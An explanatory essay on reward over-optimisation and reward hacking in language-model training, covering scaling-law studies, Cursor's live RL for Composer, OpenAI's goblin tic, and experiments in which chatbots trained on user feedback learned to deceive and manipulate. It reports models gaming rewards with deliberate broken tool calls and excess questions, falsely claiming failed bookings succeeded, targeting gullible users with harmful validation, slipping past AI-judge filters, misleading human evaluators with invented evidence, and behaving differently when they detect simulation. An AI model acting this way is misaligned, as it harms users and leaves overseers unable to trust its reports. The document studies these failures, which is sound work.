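They measured how far the language model had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from where it started. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score $R$. (They write the coefficients as α and β, but β already has a meaning here, so they appear below as $a$ and $b$.)

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the initial gain, and $b$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-$N$ selection, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. In an invented example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold score is 0.75 at $d=1$, peaks at 1 at $d=2$, and falls to 0.75 at $d=3$. The KL divergence for best-of-$N$ is $d^2 = \ln N - (N-1)/N$, so the peak comes at about 148 samples per prompt, and $d=3$ takes about 22,000. A developer who watched only the proxy's score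 would see no reason to stop at 148 samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$N$ using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its predictions up to $N = 60{,}000$.

Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Picking the highest-scoring answers partly selects for errors that happen to inflate the proxy's score, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's, but under simple assumptions about the errors it still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy scoring answers unlike the ones it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

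Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Such a penalty protects against training past the peak in the gold score if the developer knows roughly where that peak is.

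Meta's results only partly fit this picture. The true reward in Gao's experiments is whatever the labeller would say, and the equivalent at Meta is the number of hearts that real users send. P[Love]'s average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, so there is no sign that Meta had passed the peak for hearts. Helpfulness, which hearts had never measured, got worse.

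Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it captures the gap between a reward model and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. The second gap appears when, for example, labellers choose an answer that only looks right. It seems to have mattered more at Meta, because even a reward model that predicted heart reactions perfectly would have favoured cheerfulness over correct answers to dull questions.

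### Whether the curve still holds

DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

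In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the amount of optimisation that gave the highest gold score.

That peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds a little less than the one before. Their theory also suggests letting the KL divergence grow in step with $\ln M$, so ten times as much data would justify a KL divergence about 2.3 units larger. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\ln M$ without the square root fitted about as well, so I trust the diminishing returns more than the exact formula.

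Aouad and colleagues measured peak quality, which indicates little about how steeply quality falls after the peak. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and again used the gold model in place of human judges. Their result is still useful to a developer whose reward model is short of data. It wouldn't have helped Meta much, because ten times as many heart reactions would still have shown that farewells attract them.

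### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor began with Tab, a feature that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion is worth

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

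so it pays to make one only when $p$ is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, they accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar approach for Composer, the Cursor model that edits files and runs commands to complete larger tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours.

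Cursor's live training supplements its main training, which takes place in simulated coding sessions. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said the live training uses signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an answer. He added that it can only improve a model that is already good, because people wouldn't use a bad one. In a simulation, developers can also run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but a real request yields only one attempt and a much noisier signal.

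Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. An edit that survives is still better evidence of quality than a heart, because the programmer has had a chance to run the code.

Frequent updates should also reduce one cause of over-optimisation, because fresh feedback covers the answers the model gives now, including strange new ones. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total movement into $k$ rounds and training a reward model on fresh feedback in each would add $b\,d\ln k$ to the gold score. Fresh feedback doesn't help if the rule that converts behaviour into reward is wrong, and such rules caused both failures that Cursor describes.

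### Broken tool calls

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then started making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of succeeding. A genuine attempt is worth

$$0.3\times 1 + 0.7\times(-1) = -0.4.$$

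A discarded attempt has no effect on training, which amounts to a reward of 0, better than −0.4. More generally, an attempt with a chance $p$ of success has an expected reward of $2p-1$, so a broken call is the better choice on every task where the model fails more than half the time.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did this deliberately, but it could have happened without any plan. Each failure made genuine attempts at that kind of task less likely. The probabilities of all the model's options have to add up to one, so options that never received a penalty, including broken calls, became more likely.

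Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a genuine attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. A reward of 0 for doing nothing can make sense for Tab, where Cursor uses it on purpose, because a programmer who is typing may be glad to see no suggestion. But someone who has given Composer a task gets nothing from a broken call.

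In long sessions, even a correct penalty may have little effect, because one bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a more precise correction. Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point of the error and records how it changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities at that point without the hint.

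### Questions in place of edits

In the other, subtler failure, Composer began asking clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and a question contained no edit to penalize. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward ever favored an edit over another question. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, though it hasn't published the new formula.

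One way to get the incentive right would be to penalize each question slightly and credit it for the edit that follows. Suppose a successful edit earns 1, a failed edit earns −1, and a question carries a penalty of 0.2. If the user's reply raises the chance of a successful edit from 30% to 80%, asking has an expected reward of $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, compared with −0.4 for guessing. If the request was already clear enough for an 80% chance, editing at once has an expected reward of 0.6, and asking only 0.4.

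Correcting a model that asks too many questions can overshoot and produce one that never asks, which is also a nuisance. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists separate tests for how the model handles ambiguous prompts and for whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. Running both would show whether the model asks too much or too little.

### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

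Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to exploit the reward, but argue that reward hacking is "harder for the model to get away with". They say that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

That is true, but the "if" condition fails in reward hacking, which happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want. The stronger part of the argument is that users provide a check outside the reward, because programmers run the code and delete it if it doesn't work. Cassano adds that a model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently there, and that training on real sessions avoids teaching it tricks that work only in simulations.

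Cursor's own examples only partly support the claim. Broken tool calls annoy users, but that annoyance had no effect on training because Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor found that the model was asking too many questions by monitoring its behaviour, and doesn't mention complaints. Problems in simulated training are also easier to catch than the argument implies. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor used automated monitoring tools, without any users, to catch the model recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

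Users are a good check on failures they notice and penalise, provided the reward reflects the penalty, but a much weaker check on behaviour they like. Meta's users sent the aggressive version 28% more hearts while its helpfulness score fell. OpenAI's users had also seemed to approve of the flattering GPT-4o in its trial. User feedback partly explains why both problems got as far as they did.

This is probably less of a problem for code than for conversation, because charm doesn't affect whether code compiles. But some faults in code don't show up quickly. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security hole that nobody discovers for six months will count as one that the user kept.

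Frequent releases can also hide a gradual change. If the share of responses with edits fell by 1% in every cycle, no single update would look alarming, but the share would fall by 26% over 30 cycles, or a little over six days. Cursor could miss this if it compared each version only with the one before it, so it would also need to compare new versions with a fixed older one.

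## Experiments in which models learned to mislead the people rating them

Users may approve of an answer because it has misled them. It would be unethical for a company to train a chatbot to mislead real customers as an experiment, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and examined how the chatbots earned them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a less alarming version of the problem with real people, who had to judge whether an answer was correct.

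### Four simulated products

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained Meta model with 8 billion parameters. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers ran thousands of conversations, labelled the best-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising. Most of the results come from the version with the highest ratings, which they assumed a company would also choose.

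In the therapy setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as drinking, gambling or stealing, and gave good ratings to replies that supported the urge. After training, the chatbot encouraged them and sometimes added practical advice.

In the booking setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it cast doubt on the user's plans, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

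Users in the advice setting were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling or skipping prescribed medication. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. In the political setting, the chatbot was fairly sycophantic before training and agreed with even the most extreme views afterwards.

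The original model's behaviour had been almost entirely acceptable, apart from this political sycophancy and some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because KTO can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce, and the best-rated replies often went directly against its safety training.

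### Targeting two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups, because not everyone who tells a therapy chatbot about an addiction wants encouragement to continue. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful validation, and the others rewarded compassionate but firm advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

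When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to give harmful validation to those users and to behave normally with the rest. In two nearly identical example conversations, a man describes losing his temper at work and at home. The chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the notes about him described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to be more domineering.

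A simple calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose harmful validation earns +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else. If a share $q$ of users is gameable, validating a user chosen at random has an expected reward of

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1,$$

which is −0.96 when $q$ is 2%. A model that couldn't tell users apart would do best to validate nobody. But suppose some trait appears in the notes of 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others. Then about 65% of users with the trait are gameable, and validating them has an expected reward of about +0.3. The highest-scoring policy is to validate users with the trait and nobody else.

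The trait that identifies gameable users can be unrelated to gullibility. In one variant, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling someone gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful with them at first.

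The model made more mistakes when the two groups were harder to tell apart. In another variant, both groups began with identical notes and messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their responses during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Half the users were gameable in all these variants, so the result with 2% gameable users comes only from the version with explicit notes. If gameable users were both rare and hard to recognise, the model would have less to gain from guessing and might not learn to target them.

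A blog post also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* argues that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share, since a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up much less than 5% of its training data. This is plausible, and it would mean that a large product gets little protection from its scale, because a million rated conversations would include 20,000 from a 2% minority. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), which tested deliberate sabotage, offers some support. A few hundred hostile ratings measurably changed a model even when they were diluted with benign feedback.

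### What an average hides

Suppose a company examines 10,000 conversations, of which 200 are with gameable users. If the update causes harm in exactly those 200, the overall rate of harm rises by two percentage points. The rate would rise by the same amount if every user had a 2% chance of a harmful reply, but that problem would need a different remedy. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. The thumbs-up rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the users who received harmful replies liked them. The company has to measure harm separately for gameable users to detect it.

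Standard tests are even less likely to catch the behaviour, because their prompts don't contain the clue that triggers it. In the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the model's accuracy on quiz questions, and the second measures how much a user's feelings about a piece of work change the model's feedback on it. The toxicity score is the probability that at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

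| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The tests detected some change in the politics model and in the therapy model trained only on gameable users. But the booking model, which had learned to invent reservations, scored the same as the original. The advice model scored better than the original on all three tests, even though it had learned to talk people into taking risks.

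Despite the low scores, the models also showed the harmful behaviour on related topics they hadn't trained on, and the advice model consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tried it in that setting. A reader commenting on the blog post suggested adding the notes about gullible users to the test prompts, and the researchers replied that they would expect much worse scores if they did.

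### Adding safety data

One precaution is to keep teaching the model good behaviour while it learns from users. Williams and colleagues mixed comparisons from two public datasets, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. Even when these comparisons made up three-quarters of the data, harm fell only slightly in some settings.

In the therapy setting, adding safety examples from hh-rlhf to the training data improved the test scores but left the harmful behaviour largely in place, as the table shows. Sycophancy in answers fell from 0.14 to 0.06 and toxicity from 0.12 to 0.04, so a developer choosing by these scores would have picked this model over the original. This probably happened because the safety examples resembled the test prompts while the user ratings came from therapy conversations, so the model could satisfy both by behaving well in one context and badly in the other.

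### Filtering with an AI judge

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations selected for training and veto the harmful ones. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the vetoed replies as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the most promising versions didn't add up when they were combined.

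In the therapy and political settings, the conversations that passed the judge's filter were much less harmful than the model's average output, yet the model still became harmful. The blog post explains this as extrapolation. Suppose the filter removes every reply above 2 on a five-point scale of harm. If users rate the 2s higher than the 1s, training moves the model towards whatever distinguishes a 2 from a 1, such as being more validating, and it starts producing 3s and 4s. The filter discards these, but the model can keep moving in that direction without training on them. In the therapy setting, the judge eventually vetoed nearly every conversation.

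If this explanation is right, developers can't make a preference dataset safe just by deleting its harmful examples. They also need to check whether the remaining labels repeatedly favor the slightly worse of two acceptable answers.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the problem. For bookings, it had access to the tool's error message, and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception. With this filter in place, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead nudged users away from booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. The chatbot agreed that it could be, suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first, and didn't mention the error.

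This problem is subtler than the one the filter removed, because someone who was talked out of a festival may never learn that the booking tool failed, while someone who turns up at a restaurant without a reservation soon finds out. One of the two lead researchers, in his talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), compared this to whack-a-mole, since the behaviour comes back in another form because the ratings still reward it. A judge can hardly object to a single remark about subtitles. The pattern would be easier to see by comparing how often the chatbot discourages people when the tool fails and when it works.

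Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a simple way to catch the harm either. The researchers asked a therapy model, trained with 10% gameable users, to write out its motives in a private scratchpad before it replied. It occasionally described exploiting the user, but it nearly always argued that the harmful advice was for the user's own good. According to the notes in one test, thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill the user, but the model reasoned that they were wrong. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so these examples don't establish that it intended to manipulate anyone. A developer who searched the reasoning for openly manipulative plans would miss most of these cases.

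### Wrong answers that convinced real people

Wen and colleagues used human evaluators and questions with known answers. One task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. A model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task used programming problems from the APPS dataset. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests.

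The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students evaluated answers to 250 questions per task. The answers came from the models before and after training, and the evaluators didn't know which model had written which answer. They earned more for correct judgements.

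| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the first, second and third rows. If accuracy is treated as unchanged, nearly all the extra approval in the second and third rows went to wrong answers. In the first row, evaluators approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Their error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

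The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes for both reading models, and spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's answers (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the row, made more errors after the models were trained. The programming result is the least certain, because only ten people took part and the paired test gave a p-value of 0.049.

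The original reading model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for first. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but the evaluator easily found its error.

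Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that fooled people rose much less. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make a model misleading.

The exact percentages still may not generalise. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Someone with an hour would presumably make fewer mistakes, though many people who rate chatbots spend less than three minutes. The programming experiment also used a fixed reward instead of one learned from human ratings. A program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple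 tests. The correlation between this score and their judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. But a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will tend to fool people who write easy tests, so the Chatbot Arena result is stronger evidence about ordinary preference training.

Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared, and a probe of its internal activations could identify the flawed programs almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues improved the probe and tried it on their own model, which had not been deliberately corrupted, but it did little better than chance. Developers who test detectors only on planted bad behaviour may therefore overestimate how well those detectors will catch bad behaviour that emerges by accident.

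### Simulated users and small models

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works and risky choices that reliably turn out well. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, and that only a small minority of real users would need to give this kind of feedback. This is a reasonable defence of the main finding, but it doesn't help estimate how often the problem occurs in practice or how quickly it would develop.

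Real feedback is also messier than a language model's rating of every reply, because most users never click anything and some click by accident. The researchers used ratings from 1 to 10 because their simulated users were bad at giving occasional thumbs-up and thumbs-down. These ratings probably made learning easier than real clicks would, though a large company could compensate with far more data. The conversations were also short, with at most two replies to rate, so users had little chance to discover the harm and change their ratings. In conversations of up to ten turns, training was unstable and harm didn't increase much further.

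Wen's study answers part of the objection, since its evaluators were real people. Williams and colleagues call its results a conservative estimate, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it and so can't tailor its answer to that person's weaknesses. Annotators and users do differ in this way, but the two studies are too different to rank on that basis, because judging a program in ten minutes is hard, while most people can easily tell that a therapist shouldn't recommend drugs.

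The harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers tuned this training less carefully, so they regard the results as a lower bound. Still, these 2024 models are weak evidence of how a current flagship would behave. Better safety training might make newer models harder to corrupt, but a more capable model might identify gameable users from subtler clues.

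### Evidence from newer models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats the risk as a possibility and says that current methods such as RLHF "may reward models for manipulating users". It adds that explicitly training models on whether they convinced the user can make them more persuasive, but that there is limited evidence on how large such effects will be.

More recent experiments with models that use tools bear on the attempt to fix the problem by adding safety data, since a model can pass a test of what it writes and still act unsafely. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models given tools took prohibited actions in response to prompts they had refused in text-only chat, sometimes while still using the language of a refusal. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which used mock tools, reports a similar gap between safe text and safe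 tool calls in every model it tested.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how models handle legitimate requests that carry some risk. Four models that had already received safety training scored poorly. Further training aimed at safe actions improved their scores greatly, and 84% of that improvement remained after later helpfulness training. The result is more encouraging than those with safety data in the therapy setting, but the helpfulness training didn't specifically reward harm, whereas the gameable users did.

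The improvement may also be limited to tasks like those used in training. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models that imitated a safe teacher with models that imitated one that ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the models with the safe teacher had considerably more difficulty carrying the behaviour over to new tasks. More safety training on a limited set of tasks may therefore not be enough.

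None of these tool-use studies trained models on user ratings, so they don't replicate the booking experiment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a way to measure manipulation in conversations with real people. Participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance and health with a model, and some of their decisions had real stakes. The researchers separately measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and choices changed. They didn't test the effect of feedback training, but a developer could run the same experiment before and after an update.

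## How a reward for one ChatGPT personality spread to the others

The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to misbehave mainly with the users who rewarded it, but a habit learned by OpenAI's models spread well beyond the setting where it was rewarded. ChatGPT users can choose a personality, which adds style instructions to the system prompt. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, training for a personality called Nerdy taught the company's models to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, even for people who hadn't chosen Nerdy.

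ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did only trivial harm. One phrase users reported was "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). But OpenAI traced the habit to a particular reward, which it hadn't managed to do for ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

### Finding the reward

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

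A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in one personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 27 times its share of responses. Compared with all the other responses, Nerdy's rate of mentions was higher by a factor of

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

OpenAI doesn't give absolute rates. If a million responses had contained 3,000 mentions, about 2,000 would have been in the 25,000 Nerdy responses (80 per thousand) and 1,000 in the other 975,000 (about 1 per thousand).

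Some of this concentration could come from the Nerdy prompt, which instructed the model to be a playful mentor who enjoys the world's strangeness. But the prompt can't easily explain why mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881%, or about 40-fold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, as PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports. Unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt in between, the model must have changed.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how each reward signal scored answers that its models had generated during reinforcement learning. The comparison was between answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task without those words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

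That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much mentioning a goblin raised the score. If creature words had no effect on the reward, outputs containing them would score higher in about half of the datasets. It takes at least 21 datasets to get 76.2%, with the creature words scoring higher in 16 of them. A fair coin would land heads at least 16 times in 21 flips only 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the datasets were reasonably independent.

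The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the style around it. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in general, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by adding a goblin to an answer and changing nothing else, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and lists, but it doesn't report doing so. Training would have reinforced the goblins in either case, just as Meta's training reinforced farewells that merely accompanied good conversations.

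### Why the other personalities changed

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the habit could spread. To see whether it was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions over the course of training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same relative proportion. A simple model shows how this can happen. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer mentions a goblin, and suppose that

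$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = u + v\,N,$$

where $N$ is 1 with the Nerdy prompt and 0 without it. The number $u$ is a tendency shared by all conversations, and $v$ is the extra effect of the prompt. When training rewards goblins only at $N=1$, raising $u$ earns as much as raising $v$, so nothing in the reward confines the change to $v$. Raising $u$ by $\ln 10$ multiplies the odds by ten in both conditions. Mentions would go from 1% to about 9% with the prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it.

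The increase was less uniform in the released models. PC Gamer reported that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 737% under the Quirky personality, 265% under Friendly and 64% under Default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. Two releases differ in many ways, so these figures needn't match measurements taken during training. Still, 64% is far below 3,881%, and OpenAI's "nearly the same relative proportion" shouldn't be read as a description of what ChatGPT users saw. In the simple model, $v$ rose as well as $u$, and the playful personalities seem to have shared some of the rise in $v$.

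In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this case. They generated answers that all mentioned goblins and trained separate copies of small open models on them, changing only the system prompt. When trained under "You are a helpful assistant", one model, Qwen3-4B, mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. But when trained under prompts that described a persona, it mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and only 0.4% under others. For a persona prompt that copied the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points.

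This result fits poorly with OpenAI's account, in which the habit did spread from training under a persona prompt. The order of training may explain the difference. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the model the goblin habit with no system prompt, it mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. Further training under a persona prompt raised that figure to 68.0%. The same persona training had almost no effect under the other prompts when the model started without the habit.

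Zhao and colleagues attribute the spread to a default persona that influences a model's behaviour under every prompt. In their account, training changes this shared persona more when the training prompt puts the model in an internal state close to the default. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from the default, and found that behaviour learned under more distant prompts stayed more confined to those prompts (a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B). Earlier training without a system prompt moved the personas closer to the default.

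If ChatGPT works in a similar way, the effect of the Nerdy reward may have spread as far as it did because the models already had some of the habit in ordinary conversation. This is a guess, because the experiment used supervised training on small models, with a goblin in every answer, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning and a reward that only tended to favour goblins.

### How GPT-5.5 picked up the habit

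The goblin references also spread through reused training data. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarding a playful style makes the model mention goblins more often, and some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning. Training on these examples then makes the model mention goblins more readily. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

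If developers save an answer that mentions goblins as training data without the Nerdy prompt, the next model learns it as an ordinary way to reply. Copying alone doesn't make the habit more common, because a model that matches data with goblins in 2% of answers will mention them in about 2% of its own. The habit grows only if a reward, or the choice of which answers to keep, favours answers that mention goblins. If those answers are 1.5 times as likely as others to be kept, their odds rise by half in each round, and their share grows from 2% to about 13% after five rounds. OpenAI doesn't describe how it chose the answers it reused.

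GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did when Nerdy wasn't in use. A company can reward a personality during training and then not offer it. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so its training may have included the faulty reward as well as the contaminated examples. OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed.

### Which fixes treat the cause

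OpenAI removed the original cause, a reward that favoured mentions of goblins. It also filtered out training data containing creature words so that later models wouldn't learn the habit.

In mid-March, before either of these could help a new model, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped, as expected, since the Nerdy prompt had accounted for two-thirds of them. But retiring a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever had spread to the other personalities remained.

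Employees noticed the goblins immediately in GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids mentioning six named creatures and any other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It doesn't remove the model's underlying tendency to mention them. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wants the goblins back.

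Instructions don't always stop a trained behavior, either. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept every harmful request, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of harmful requests, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

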